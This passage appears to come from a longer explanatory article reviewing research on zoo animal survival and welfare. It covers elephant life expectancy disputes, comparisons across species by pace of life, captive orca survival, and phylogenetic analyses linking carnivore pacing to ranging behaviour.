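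Differences in sex ratio and in whether infant deaths are counted can also distort the comparison. In 2004 the zoo researchers Wiese and Willis put the life expectancy of African elephants in North American zoos at 33 years and compared it with 32.5 years for Amboseli, which made the two look equal. Mason and Veasey objected that the zoo figure left out infant deaths while the Amboseli figure included them. About 80% of the zoo elephants were also female, and females live longer. Without infant deaths, Amboseli females averaged 44 years and males 30. A population with four females for every male would average about 41, eight years more than the zoo elephants.

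Even a protected park may be a lenient standard for zoos. In Samburu, another Kenyan reserve, about 10% of calves died in their first five years, a lower rate than in Amboseli. Mortality among timber-elephant calves also falls to about 10% after excluding deaths that a zoo should be able to prevent, such as those from snakebite. Saragusty and colleagues, whose calculations Mason and Veasey review, concluded that zoos should lose no more than 10% of their calves.

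The right reference population depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether a particular elephant would live longer in a zoo than in a region with heavy poaching should count deaths from poaching. Those deaths should be excluded when judging whether captivity suits elephants, because otherwise an increase in poaching could make zoos look better. The second question is the relevant one for predicting which species thrive in captivity.

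### Improvement since 2008

*The historical development of zoo elephant survivorship* (Scherer, Bingaman Lackey and colleagues, 2022) goes back to 1910 and adds North American zoos to the European ones. Adults of both species came to live longer over the whole period. From 1960 onwards, the improvement was statistically significant for African elephants, meaning chance alone would rarely produce it, and close to significant for Asian elephants. Survival under the age of 10 did not change significantly after 1960. It was better in African elephants, most likely because the herpesvirus kills so many young Asian ones.

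Scherer and colleagues found that zoo elephants now survive better than some populations outside zoos and worse than others. They suggest judging zoos mainly by whether survival keeps improving, not by comparison with a particular wild population. This avoids the argument over Amboseli, and it would reveal when survival in a zoo population had stopped improving. But the trend alone doesn't show whether elephants do well in captivity, because survival can improve for fifty years while elephants still die young.

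The newest study, *Temporal improvements in elephant longevity challenge the notion of compromised survival in zoos* (Sach et al., *Scientific Reports*, July 2026), analysed records of more than 3,000 African and Asian elephants in zoos worldwide. Life expectancy rose by as much as 21% in females and 44% in males between 1960–1992 and 1992–2024, according to the Zoological Society of London (ZSL, 2026), which led the research. In the later period, zoo elephants survived about as well as elephants in Amboseli, Samburu and the Myanmar timber camps, and in some comparisons better.

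*ZIMS in Research*, an account by Species360, which runs the zoo database, reports that infant survival rose by 6% in African females and 7% in African males, but by only 1% in Asian females. Survival between infancy and adulthood rose by 7% in African females, 8% in African males and 4% in Asian females. Scherer and colleagues had found no significant change in young elephants, though they studied only two continents and grouped infants with older juveniles. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances* notes that zoos now report more early deaths than they used to. This makes past survival look higher than it was, so the true gains may be slightly larger than the records suggest.

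Sach and colleagues chose 1992 as the dividing line because zoos began to change how they kept elephants soon afterwards. Zoos built larger and more complex enclosures, replaced hard floors with sand, varied the food and gave more thought to which elephants lived together. Veterinary care also improved. Because these changes happened over the same decades, the records can't show which one helped most, or whether something else caused some of the gain.

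The records also cannot yet show the full effect of the newer methods. No elephant born after 1992 was older than 32 in 2024, so all the data on deaths at 40 or 50 come from animals that grew up under the old methods. If Clubb's team was right that early life affects adult survival, elephants born recently may do better than today's figures suggest. But many of the older animals in those figures came from the wild, and zoo-born elephants may not live as long.

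### A median of 17 and a life expectancy of 40

Chris Lewis, in *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, reports that life expectancies in the 2026 study range from 30 years for African males to 40 for Asian females. Comparing the latter figure with the 2008 median of 18.9 years for Asian females does not establish that their lives have doubled in length.

The 2026 figures show that most of the gap between 18.9 and 40 years is not due to better care. If Asian females can now expect to live 40 years, and female life expectancy rose by at most 21%, it must already have been at least 33 years in the period from 1960 to 1992. Much of the 2008 data, which gave the figure of 18.9, came from those same decades.

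Some of the difference arises because a median and an average respond differently to the same deaths. If many animals die young and the rest live to a great age, the median can be low while the long-lived animals pull the average up. The 2008 median also covered only zoo-born females in Europe, whereas the 2026 study covered zoos worldwide. In 2004, Wiese and Willis put the median for Asian females in European zoos at 41.9 years, more than twice the figure that Clubb's team published in 2008. Both figures were medians for Europe, so the difference must come from which animals and deaths each team counted. Clubb's team excluded wild-caught females from its figure, although they made up most of the population and lived longer.

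Sach and colleagues measured progress fairly because they used the same method on the same population in both periods. Their finding of improvement is therefore more reliable than any comparison of their figures with those from 2008.

### Born Free's reply

Lewis works for Born Free, a charity that campaigns to phase out elephants in British zoos, and published its reply in August 2026. The main objection is to the reference populations. The 2026 study included deaths caused by people in its figures for wild African elephants because many wild populations face such threats. Lewis answers that zoos should not take credit for their elephants outliving animals that face poaching and conflict with people. Clubb's figures support this objection, since the median lifespan of Amboseli females was 20 years longer when the team excluded deaths caused by people. African zoo elephants could match the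 lower Amboseli median and still fall 20 years short of the higher one.

Samburu raises the same problem. Lewis notes that, according to the source of the Samburu data, survival there is significantly lower than in comparable populations. Yet Mason and Veasey had used Samburu as an example of unusually low calf mortality. Comparing captive elephants with Samburu's therefore apparently sets a high standard for calf survival but a low one for overall survival.

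The objection is weaker for Asian elephants, because zoo elephants are compared with captive-born timber elephants, and poachers and insurgents killed only 42 elephants in the Myanmar records that Clubb's team used. Lewis still calls timber work exploitation, and Mason and Veasey agree that welfare in the camps can be poor. But zoos compared badly with the camps' survival figures in 2008, so it would be inconsistent to reject those figures now that zoos have caught up.

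Zoos do poorly on infant survival, whichever study's figures are used. Lewis reports that, even in the recent period, African female calves and Asian calves of both sexes were less likely to reach their first birthday in zoos than in the reference populations. A population can therefore lose more of its young than its reference population does and still match it on overall survival, if enough of the older animals live long.

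Lewis also objects that the study does not compare individual zoos. Average survival could rise if most zoos improved, even while elephants at a few continued to suffer and die early. This limits what a visitor can conclude from the average about any particular zoo, though it doesn't make the average wrong.

Lewis's comparison of the new life expectancies with the greatest ages that wild elephants reach is less convincing, because averages are always well below maximums. A life expectancy of 40 is about half of a maximum of 75 to 80, but the median in Amboseli was only 35.9 with all deaths included.

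Both sides have an interest in the answer. ZSL keeps elephants at Whipsnade Zoo and, according to Lewis, funded the 2026 study together with Species360, whose members are zoos and similar institutions. Ros Clubb worked for the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity that had funded some of the team's earlier research, but two of Clubb's co-authors had been paid consultants to zoos or safari parks. All the studies used zoos' own records. The main disputes are over which animals and deaths to count, and readers can check those choices whoever paid for the work. Both sides agree that an elephant can live long in poor health or distress.

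### Better and worse elephant zoos

Outcomes for zoo elephants vary greatly by region. Mason and Veasey cite figures from Saragusty and colleagues showing that 21% of African elephant calves in European zoos died before the age of five, stillbirths included, compared with 45% in North America. Infertility was also more common in North America, where about a third of African females aged 11 to 35 were not ovulating, compared with 13% in a European survey that covered mostly animals of breeding age. If captivity alone caused these problems, the rates should not differ this much between two groups of zoos.

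*Determining Connections between the Daily Lives of Zoo Elephants and Their Welfare* introduced a large project in 2016 that looked for features of care associated with better health and behaviour in North American zoos. Company and daily management mattered for several measures, and enclosure size mattered less than the researchers had expected. Elephants that spent more time alone, or had moved between zoos more often, performed more stereotypic behaviour during the day, while those that spent time with young elephants performed less. Hard floors were associated with worse feet and joints. African females given varied enrichment, such as food that takes effort to reach, had better reproductive health. These are associations, and some elephants may spend time alone because they were already difficult. Still, zoos can change most of these conditions without buying more land.

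Finch, Sach and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal Improvements in Zoo-Housed Elephant Welfare*, found little stereotypic behaviour and suitable amounts of feeding and rest among the Asian elephants at Whipsnade Zoo. The researchers worked for the society that owns the zoo, and one good zoo is little evidence about the others, but the study shows that pacing and swaying need not take up much of a captive elephant's day.

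Elsewhere the problems are common. Lewis cites a 2021 report by the Elephant Welfare Group, requested by the UK government, which found foot problems in 74% of elephants in UK zoos, much as in 2006, and stereotypic behaviour in a third. Adult females lived in groups averaging 2.7, and half of the zoos did not let their elephants move freely between indoors and outdoors year-round. The report also found that captive-born elephants had a median lifespan of under 20 years, because so many died early. This is close to the 2008 figures, which suggests that the rise in average life expectancy has not yet extended to elephants born in British zoos.

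The reported share of elephants that show stereotypic behaviour depends on who observes them and when. In a study by Harris and colleagues that Mason and Veasey review, 54% of 77 elephants in British and Irish zoos showed it during the day, as did 68% of the 41 watched for 24 hours. The same team saw none of 42 working elephants in Assam, India, do it by day, but their handlers said that nine (21%) did. British keepers gave a figure of 73% for their own Asian elephants. Comparing handlers' reports with keepers' reports is fairer than comparing either with daytime observations, and by that comparison zoo elephants are still more than three times as likely to show the behaviour.

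Zoo elephants also bred far less than the reference populations. Between 1960 and 2005, Asian elephants in European zoos produced about one female calf a year for every 100 females of prime breeding age, compared with five in Myanmar. For African elephants, the figures were about 1.5 in zoos and eight in Amboseli. Much of the gap arose because many females in zoos had no access to a male. But zoo females also stopped breeding in their early thirties, compared with the late forties in Myanmar and the early fifties in Amboseli, and cysts and other disorders of the reproductive tract became more common after 30. Excess fat, stress and the lack of early pregnancies could each contribute.

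### What can now be said about elephant lifespans

Mason's 2010 statement that zoo elephants have shortened lives was true of adult females in European zoos between 1960 and 2005, but it is out of date as a description of all zoo elephants today. Adults now live longer, and Asian elephants in zoos appear to survive about as well overall as captive-born timber elephants in Myanmar. African elephants in zoos survive as well as wild populations in which people still kill some of the animals. It is unknown whether they live as long as protected elephants that die only of natural causes, and the median lifespan of 56 years in Amboseli makes this doubtful.

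If we judge each measure separately, elephants still do not count as thriving in zoos. Too many calves, particularly Asian ones, die in their first year, and stereotypic behaviour remains much more common in zoo elephants than in working elephants. The low birth rate is weaker evidence, because zoos caused much of it by keeping males and females apart.

The improvement also shows that a species' record in captivity can change within a few decades, much less than an elephant's lifetime. *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* found that slow-living mammals gain less from a zoo's protection than fast-living ones, so elephants may still have started at a disadvantage.

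## Checking how much a species can gain from protection

A zoo can only prevent deaths that would otherwise have happened. Lions kill many zebras but few adult elephants, so keeping lions out helps zebras much more. When zoo animals outlive their wild relatives, the reason may be that they escaped such dangers, not that their care was especially good. A species that lives only as long in zoos as in the wild may have had little to gain from protection.

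### Pace of life

Pace of life is how fast a species matures, breeds and dies. Fast species, such as tree shrews and weasels, start breeding early, and many die early from predators or fights with their own species. Slow species, such as elephants, take years to mature and have few young, and few of their adults die each year.

*Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*, a 2016 paper by the biologist Morgane Tidière and others, tested whether pace of life predicts how much a species gains from living in a zoo. The researchers compared zoo records for 59 mammal species with figures from earlier studies of free-living populations of the same species. They defined longevity as the age by which 90% of the animals alive at one year had died. This definition excludes infant deaths and keeps one exceptionally old animal from distorting the result.

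The University of Zurich's *Most Mammals Have a Greater Life Expectancy in Zoos* reports that 84% of the species studied lived longer in zoos than in the wild, including all 15 carnivores. Species that lived longer in the wild also tended to live longer in zoos, but the differences between species were much smaller there. On logarithmic scales, the slope of zoo longevity against wild longevity was 0.33 for males and 0.35 for females. A slope of 1 would have meant that short-lived and long-lived species gained in the same proportion.

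In an invented example, a fast species has a longevity of 2 years in the wild and 8 in zoos, and a slow species has a longevity of 16 years in the wild, eight times the fast one's. If both lie on a line with a slope of one-third, the slow species' longevity in zoos is only twice the fast one's, because the cube root of eight is two. That makes it 16 years, the same as in the wild. Protection quadruples the fast species' longevity and adds nothing to the slow one's, and an even slower species on the same line would lose years. Real species lie above and below the line, so the slope describes a tendency and can't predict the result for any one species.

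Death rates followed a similar pattern. For each species, the researchers found the lowest yearly death rate that adults reached at any age. This rate varied widely among species in the wild but much less in zoos, and a species' rate in zoos was hardly related to its rate in the wild. Fast species typically had a lower rate in zoos than in the wild, while slow species typically had a higher one. Slow species may therefore have faced some harm in zoos, as well as having less to gain. The researchers suggest that starting to breed earlier in captivity might reduce these species' survival.

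Errors in the wild data could explain some of the line's flatness. One wild sample, of female American mink, had only 30 animals. If chance makes a species' wild longevity look too short, the species will seem to gain more from a zoo than it does. But the errors would have to be larger than the real differences between species to turn a true slope of 1 into 0.33, which is hard to believe of a sample that ranged from tree shrews to African buffalo. The pattern also held when the researchers adjusted for body size and for how much grass each ruminant eats in the wild.

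### Old records of long-lived animals

A more serious problem is the age of the zoo records. The researchers used only extinct cohorts, meaning groups of animals born in the same period whose members had all died. If they had counted only the dead animals from a recent generation, they would have selected those that died young. They set the cut-off year for births at 2013 minus three-quarters of the species' greatest recorded lifespan, which gives 2004 for a species that can live 12 years and 1968 for one that can live 60.

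The results for slow species therefore describe the zoos of several decades ago. If care has improved for every species since then, slow species would seem to gain less simply because their data are older. The researchers accept that this might explain part of their result. One of them, Jean-François Lemaître, said in 2016 that it would take thirty years to find out whether changes made then affected longevity. Survival analysis shortens the wait because it also counts animals that are still alive.

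### Gains under newer care

In *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances* (2023), Tidière and another team analysed the survival of 8,864 harbour seals, California sea lions, polar bears and bottlenose dolphins in zoos and aquariums. They report that life expectancy from the age of one rose in all four species, by 4% to more than threefold. Between 2005 and 2020, life expectancy in captivity was 1.65 to 3.55 times that in the wild for females, and 1.77 to 3.24 times for males. Before 1990, seals, sea lions and dolphins lived about as long in captivity as in the wild. Captive polar bears outlived wild ones in every period.

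None of these four species has a fast pace of life, so the small benefit to slow species in the 2016 study cannot be a fixed limit. The size of the newer gains depends partly on the wild populations used for comparison because, as with elephants, zoos look better when those populations are in trouble. The wild polar bears came from western Hudson Bay, where the sea ice is changing. One of the two wild dolphin populations lived in a Florida lagoon and had health problems caused by human activity, though the other gave similar results. Some of the improvement in dolphins may also have come from keeping fewer wild-caught animals, which survived less well than captive-born ones.

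The marine mammal study's figures for infant deaths are less convincing. It reports first-year mortality of 8 to 26% across the four species between 2005 and 2020. *The historical development of juvenile mortality and adult longevity in zoo-kept carnivores* (Roller, Müller and colleagues, 2021) gives 52% for polar bears in the most recent decade, almost the same as the figure from Bandeli and colleagues. The marine mammal study's figures are probably lower because it left out animals of unrecorded sex, which made up 14.4% of the records and had mostly died in their first year. This omission hardly affects its life expectancies, which are calculated from the age of one. Polar bears in zoos thus seem to live longer as adults than wild bears do, but to lose at least as many cubs.

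Roller and colleagues studied animals from 95 carnivore species born in zoos between 1950 and 2019. Over that period, first-year mortality fell, and a growing share of one-year-olds reached half of their species' maximum lifespan. Adult longevity improved by similar amounts across carnivore families, but gains in infant survival varied. They conclude that a species' longevity in zoos reflects the period studied and is not a permanent trait. The records did not distinguish culled animals from those that died of disease or accident, though Roller and colleagues doubt that a decline in culling explains the trend.

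Big cats' survival in zoos has improved over an even longer period. In 2026 Nielsen, Mastromonaco and Roy reported on 41,244 lions, tigers, jaguars, leopards and snow leopards born in zoos since 1874. Those born in the most recent decade lived nearly five years longer on average than those born in the early twentieth century, a 1.7-fold increase that implies a rise from about 7 years to about 12. An earlier report on the same species, *Continuous enhancement in management, care, and welfare in Panthera species* (2024), gives a larger increase for female tigers, from about 5.5 years to 13. Lions born in zoos now have a longer life expectancy than wild lions. Species360 links the progress to balanced diets, which zoos introduced in the mid-twentieth century, and to shared breeding records, which began in the 1960s. Four zoos helped fund the study.

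Improvement has been less consistent among the largest plant-eaters. *Historical development of the survivorship of zoo rhinoceroses* (Wittwer, Roller and colleagues, 2023) compared three species. White rhinos survived best and black rhinos worst. Survival improved over time in both, but not in the greater one-horned rhino. All three are large, slow-living animals, so pace of life does not explain the differences. *Feeding Management of African Rhinos (Ceratotherium simum, Diceros bicornis) in European Zoos* notes that survival improved more in black rhinos than in white rhinos but is still lower. It suggests that black rhinos may be more prone to stress and disease, or harder to feed because they are browsers.

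Meireles, Scherer and colleagues (2025), in *Historical survivorship and demographic structure of zoo-housed hippopotamuses (Hippopotamidae)*, found that the survival of adult common hippos in zoos had not changed since 1900. It was still better than in the only wild population with suitable records, which researchers studied in Uganda in the 1960s. Either common hippos already live about as long as they can, or zoos have yet to discover something they need. Adult pygmy hippos began to survive better only in the last two decades, when zoos took more interest in their biology and published guidelines for their care. Pygmy hippos had therefore not reached their limit during the long period without progress, and the same could be true of common hippos.

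### The dispute over captive orcas

Orcas, or killer whales, mature late and live long. In the Pacific Northwest, females usually have their first surviving calf at 12 to 14 and can live to about 80. Based on this slow pace of life alone, we would expect captivity to add little to their survival. Researchers disagree about whether it shortens their lives.

Two studies from 2015 differ on how long captive orcas live. Jett and Ventre found that captive orcas had a median survival time of 12.0 years in US facilities and 4.4 years elsewhere, and that fewer captive than wild orcas survived to various ages. Robeck and colleagues put the life expectancy of captive orcas at 47.7 years, about the same as for wild females. Marino, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *An update on captive cetacean welfare*, agree with Jett and Ventre. Jaakkola, Bruck and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Misrepresentation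 of Science Undermines Productive Discourse on Animal Welfare Policy*, criticised an earlier review in which Marino and others made much the same case.

Their strongest criticism is that Jett and Ventre counted captive orcas from birth and included stillbirths, whereas the studies of wild orcas started at six months. One estimate is that between 37 and 50% of wild calves die before then, although later work suggested that this range might be too high. If 45 out of every 100 calves reached the age of 15 both in captivity and in the wild, survival in captivity would be recorded as 45%. But if 40 of the wild calves died before six months, researchers would count only the other 60, and survival in the wild would appear to be 75%.

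The age at which counting starts affects life expectancy just as strongly. If wild females that reach six months live another 46 years on average, and 40% of calves die before that age, life expectancy from birth is only about 28 years. Marino and colleagues also point out that most captive orcas die before thirty, but at that rate of calf loss, most wild orcas probably would too.

Robeck's figure has a different weakness, which is that it comes from a yearly death rate assumed to stay the same throughout life. If 2% of animals died every year regardless of age, they would live about 50 years on average. But death rates rise in old age, so a population of mostly young adults can have a low death rate for a while even if none of them is likely to reach 50. Marino's earlier review rejected Robeck's estimate for this reason. Jaakkola and colleagues reply that the review accepted older studies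 that make the same assumption and that found captive orcas dying sooner than wild ones. To be consistent, the review would have to treat both sets of results alike, but that does not make the figure of 47.7 years reliable.

The two sides also interpret calf deaths differently. Jett and Ventre found that about 26% of calves born in captivity died within six months, which they considered broadly in line with the wild. Jaakkola and colleagues cite this finding against the earlier review, which had called the number of calf deaths in captivity alarming. Marino and colleagues consider merely matching the wild a poor result, because captive calves have vets and regular food and face no predators. Mason and Veasey made the same argument about elephants. It is reasonable to expect zoo animals to survive better than wild ones, but if orcas only matched the wild, that would not show that captivity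 shortens their lives.

Captive orcas now survive better than they used to. Those that entered captivity after January 1985 had a median survival time of 11.8 years, compared with 3.9 years for earlier arrivals. It is still unknown whether they now live as long as wild orcas, because none of these studies measures survival from the same age in both groups while also allowing for death rates that change over a lifetime. Such a comparison would also have few animals, since North America has only 18 captive orcas. SeaWorld, which keeps orcas, does not contribute to the database used in the 2023 study of marine mammals.

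Researchers disagree much less about bottlenose dolphins, which belong to the same family as orcas. In 2019 Jaakkola and Willis estimated that bottlenose dolphins in US facilities had a mean life expectancy of 28.2 years, significantly higher than in two of three wild populations. Marino and colleagues accept that captive dolphins survive at least as well as some wild ones. Marino works for a project that is creating a sea sanctuary for captive whales, and Jaakkola works for a centre that keeps dolphins, so a shared interest is unlikely to explain their agreement. Jaakkola's co-authors on the 2020 paper disagreed among themselves about whether anyone should keep orcas.

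### Survival and behaviour

How well a species should survive in a zoo depends partly on its pace of life. A fast-living species that lives only as long in a zoo as in the wild is doing badly, because the zoo removes most of what would have killed it. The same result is less worrying in a slow-living species, though the gains in marine mammals suggest that zoos should still try to improve on it.

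Pace of life is a much weaker guide to an animal's welfare during the extra years. All 15 carnivore species in the 2016 study lived longer in zoos, but Marino and colleagues cite an estimate that 82% of wild carnivores in zoos perform stereotypic behaviour. Roller and colleagues warn that if an animal's welfare is poor, a longer life may only mean a longer period of poor welfare. Captive orcas often damage their teeth by biting and grinding them against hard surfaces in their tanks. In one survey of orcas in the United States and Spain, about 69% had fractured teeth in the lower jaw. Survival curves would not reveal these injuries unless they led to a fatal infection.

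## Comparing species with one another: carnivores that roam

Captive red foxes that pace typically do so less than 1% of the time, while captive grey seals that repeatedly swim the same loop typically do so more than half the time. Kroshko, Clubb and colleagues (2016) report both figures in *Stereotypic route-tracing in captive Carnivora is predicted by species-typical home range sizes*. Both behaviours are forms of route-tracing, which researchers often call pacing. Comparing only these two species can't explain the difference, because they also differ in diet, size, habitat and many other traits. With twenty or more species, researchers can check whether pacing increases with one trait while the others vary.

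### One value for each species

To test whether species with large ranges in the wild pace more in captivity, a researcher needs two numbers for each species: the outcome, which is how much its captive members pace, and the trait, which is how large an area its wild members use. *Phylogenetic comparative methods*, a guide for zoo researchers (Mellor, McDonald Kinkaid and Mason, 2018), recommends medians, because a few extreme animals can distort a mean. It also advises collecting the trait values without knowing the outcomes, so that researchers' hopes for the result can't influence which field studies they include.

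Kroshko's team took its outcome data from decades of published zoo studies. It excluded observations that lasted less than a day and animals whose housing or companions had recently changed. About a quarter of the studies included animals that also appeared in other studies, so the team merged those records to count each animal once. It then calculated a median for each species and kept only species with at least five affected animals. Its data on species' traits came from an existing mammal database and from field studies that lasted at least ten months.

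Zoo researchers prefer to study animals that already pace, so published studies can't show what share of a species paces. The team therefore measured only how much time the animals that pace spend doing it. By this measure, a species in which one animal in ten paces all day scores worse than one in which every animal paces for an hour.

### Why relatives are not independent evidence

With two numbers for each species, the obvious next step is to plot them and fit a straight line. But related species resemble each other because they inherited many of the same features, so ten similar cats don't provide ten separate pieces of evidence. Mellor's 2018 guide illustrates the problem with an imaginary study of whether captive birds suffer because they can't fly. Here is a smaller version, also with invented figures:

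| Species | Flight in the wild, hours a day | Time spent on stereotypic behaviour in captivity |
|---|---|---|
| Flamingo A | 1 | 5% |
| Flamingo B | 2 | 4% |
| Swallow A | 9 | 21% |
| Swallow B | 10 | 20% |

In an ordinary regression, which fits the best straight line to the four points, flight would account for 97% of the variation in stereotypic behaviour. Yet within each pair, the bird that flies more shows slightly less stereotypic behaviour. The overall correlation comes entirely from the difference between flamingos and swallows, which also differ in size, diet and much else.

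The biologist Joseph Felsenstein's solution, published in 1985, is to analyse the differences between relatives. Two flamingo species and two swallow species give three differences, called independent contrasts: one between the flamingos, one between the swallows, and one between the averages of the two groups. Groups that separated long ago have had more time to become different by chance, so the researcher divides each contrast by the square root of the total time its two sides have evolved separately. If each pair split 2 million years ago, its members have 4 million years of separate evolution between them, and the divisor is 2. If flamingos and swallows split 73 million years ago, the divisor is about 12.

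After this scaling, flight rises by 0.5 and stereotypic behaviour falls by 0.5 in each contrast within a group. The contrast between the groups shrinks from 8 hours and 16 percentage points to about 0.67 and 1.33. The researcher then fits a line to the three contrasts and makes it pass through zero, because the choice of which species to subtract from which is arbitrary. Flight now explains only 7% of the variation.

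Many newer studies use phylogenetic generalised least squares, a form of regression that adjusts its correction for shared ancestry to fit the data. It estimates a number from 0 to 1, called lambda. At 1, relatives resemble each other as much as they would if their traits had drifted at random since they split, and the method gives the same answer as independent contrasts. At 0, close relatives are no more alike than distant ones, and the method works almost like an ordinary regression. Biologists are unsure of parts of the family tree, so they often repeat the analysis with many slightly different trees.

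Even after correcting for ancestry, differences in how species are kept can skew a comparison. Kroshko's team found that wide-ranging carnivores often lived in enclosures with little cover, which might itself cause pacing. When the team added cover to the regression, range size still predicted pacing among species with similar amounts of cover. Researchers can only control for conditions that someone recorded, however, and even a well-controlled comparison shows only an association.

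### Leaving out one species at a time

In a sample of about twenty species, a single unusual one can change the slope of the fitted line. Researchers check for this by removing each species in turn and repeating the analysis. Mellor and Mason use software that flags a species as influential if removing it shifts an estimate by more than two standardised units, then test whether the result holds without that species. If removing polar bears makes a link disappear, the link may not hold for carnivores in general. An influential species can also hide a link, and removing it then makes the result stronger.

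Small samples can also easily miss a real link. Mellor's 2018 guide cites a recommended minimum of 20 species, and with fewer than that, failing to find a link is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Ranging or hunting?

In 2003 Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason compared 33 species to test whether carnivores in zoos pace because they can't hunt or because they can't roam. Many researchers had long accepted the hunting explanation, which was reasonable because pacing often peaks before meals and decreases when keepers make animals work for their food. Clubb had spent three years examining studies from about 40 zoos, according to Milius, who reported on the work for *Science News* and called it controversial.

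Clubb and Mason found that how far a species ranges in the wild predicted how it fared in captivity, but measures of hunting and diet didn't. Among animals that showed stereotypic behaviour, those from species that travel far each day in the wild, or that are both heavy and wide-ranging, spent more time on it. More captive infants died in species with large ranges or long daily journeys, and in territorial species. They also looked up infant deaths in the wild, to check that wide-ranging species didn't simply lose more young everywhere.

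Scientific American reported at the time that a typical polar bear enclosure is about a millionth the size of the bear's minimum home range. But most enclosures are tiny beside a wild range, so this comparison alone doesn't show that lack of space is the cause. A fox with a range of one square kilometre, for example, would have a ten-thousandth of it in a pen of 100 square metres. Clubb and Mason suggested remedies besides more space, including more viewpoints, less predictable days and more chances to avoid visitors and other animals.

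### A larger sample and a lost result

Kroshko's team, which included Clubb and Mason, expanded the database from about 800 animals to over 1,300, of which about 450 performed stereotypic behaviour. The stricter minimum of five affected animals per species left 21 species in the data on pacing. Range size still predicted pacing, now regardless of body mass. Daily travel distance also seemed to predict pacing, but that link disappeared once the team controlled for range size. Among species with ranges of similar size, those that travelled further each day tended to pace less, although the team had the necessary data for only about ten species.

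The team also found more pacing in species that chase their prey over long distances, such as cheetahs. This revived a version of the hunting explanation, but the evidence came from five species. Chase distance was also one of 13 traits that the team tested against pacing. If none of the 13 mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one passing the usual 5% threshold by luck would still be about even. Luck alone would produce a link as strong as the one for range size in about one in 500 tests, and as strong as the one for chase distance in about one in 80. Mellor and Mason report that a later analysis did not reproduce the chase-distance result.

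The link with infant deaths disappeared. The new database covered more than 25,000 births, yet neither range size nor daily travel predicted how many infants died within 30 days. Only body mass did, possibly because the young of large species are easier to count. The source of the birth records had stopped publishing them in 2000, so the researchers had to reuse the old figures for the original species and add 18 new species. They couldn't tell whether the 2003 result was a fluke or they had missed a real effect.

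The researchers had also hoped to find out why roaming species pace. If the animals miss roaming, those caught as adults should pace most, because they have experienced it. If confinement impairs the developing brain, animals raised in captivity should pace most. The researchers wrote to zoos and to scientists who had published earlier studies, but could establish where an animal was born in only about 15% of cases, so they gave up on the test.

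In *Impacts of natural history and exhibit factors on carnivore welfare* (2019), a separate group, Miller, Ivy and colleagues, examined range size in 80 carnivores from 34 species at San Diego's zoo and safari park. Wide-ranging species again tended to pace more, though Bandeli and colleagues describe this only as a trend. Females of wide-ranging species also produced fewer live young after mating, and range size explained about 25% of the variation in that measure among 15 species.

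### The daily-to-annual travel ratio

By this stage, range size was a fairly reliable but weak predictor of pacing. Nobody knew why it predicted pacing, since wide-ranging carnivores differ from others in many ways. Bandeli and colleagues tested 12 of these differences, including an itinerant lifestyle, in which an animal uses a small part of its annual range at a time before moving to another.

They measured this lifestyle with a ratio. The data and code for the study (2023) give its two ingredients for each species, the median distance that an animal travels in a day and its median annual home range. The researchers treat the range as a circle and use its circumference as a minimum estimate of the distance travelled in a year:

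Annual distance = 2 × √(π × annual home range)

Ratio = daily distance ÷ annual distance

A low ratio of daily travel distance to range circumference indicates an itinerant species. Suppose an animal travels 7 km a day and has a range of 100 square kilometres. A circle of that area has a circumference of 35.4 km, so the ratio is 7 ÷ 35.4, or about 0.20. If the animal travelled the same distance each day but had a range of 10,000 square kilometres, the circumference would be 354 km and the ratio about 0.02.

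| Species | Ratio | Days of normal travel needed to equal one lap of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Red fox | 1.17 | 0.9 |
| Coyote | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| American mink | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Wolf | 0.08 | 12.5 |

The "annual distance" is the length of a single lap around the range, treated as a circle, which has the shortest boundary of any shape with the same area. It is much shorter than the distance an animal walks in a year. A red fox can have a ratio above 1 because it travels further in a day than the distance around its range, which it can do by crossing the same ground repeatedly.

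### How twelve traits became one

Bandeli's team first checked which of the 12 traits went with range size. It then tested whether each remaining trait predicted pacing, and whether the link survived after allowing for range size. Only the links with predation risk and the ratio did, so the team put those two traits into one model to see which of them mattered. The eliminations went as follows:

| Trait | Result |
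|---|---|
| Energy needs of the whole group, diet type, share of hunted prey in the diet, size of the hippocampus | No link with range size |
| Daily travel distance, productivity of the habitat | Linked with range size but not with pacing |
| Territoriality | Not testable, because only two species were non-territorial |
| Body mass, energy needs of an individual, population density | Link with pacing disappeared after allowing for range size |
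| Risk of predation | Link with pacing disappeared after allowing for the ratio |
| Daily-to-annual travel ratio | Still predicted pacing |

The pacing data covered 456 animals from 27 species, but not every species had a value for every trait. Range size alone explained 18% of the variation in pacing among 23 species. The ratio alone explained 63% among 19 species, and the more itinerant species paced more. Polar bears and the Eurasian lynx both influenced this result. The figure fell to 44% without polar bears, rose to 69% without the lynx, and was 53% without either.

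In the model that included both the ratio and range size, both at first seemed to predict pacing, but the separate effect of range size came from polar bears. When the researchers excluded polar bears, the ratio still predicted pacing, but range size no longer improved the prediction. Range size had probably seemed important because wide-ranging carnivores tend to be itinerant.

The jump from 18% to 63% exaggerates the improvement. The two models used different sets of species and corrected differently for ancestry, with a lambda of 0.52 in one and 0 in the other. The model with both traits explained only 42% of the variation among the 19 species, less than the ratio explained on its own. In an ordinary regression, adding a useless trait would have lowered the figure by about three points at most, so these percentages can't all be on the same scale. The steps of elimination and the tests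 without polar bears are better evidence for the ratio than the 63% figure.

Since the ratio depends partly on range size, a lower ratio among species with equal ranges can only mean a shorter daily journey. The finding therefore implies that, among such species, those that cover less ground each day pace more. Kroshko's team had seen a hint of this pattern, but the two studies share much of their data and can't count as independent evidence. The pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that carnivores pace because they miss walking long distances.

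The ratio was less strongly linked to the deaths of young animals. Bandeli and colleagues had death rates up to the age of one year for 42 species, but had the ratio for only 22 of them. Among those 22, the ratio explained 13% of the variation in death rates, which were higher in itinerant species. Range size explained none of the variation in a sample of 33 species. After the team allowed for how helpless each species' young are at birth, the ratio explained 28% of the remaining variation, or 16% without polar bears.

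### Control, novelty or mental challenge

Cosby (2024), in *Enhancing Animal Welfare in Captivity*, reports that a polar bear uses less than 1% of its annual range in a day. The bear has to decide when to leave an area and where to go next, then deal with a place that may have changed or that it has never seen. In a zoo enclosure, keepers make most of these decisions and the surroundings stay much the same.

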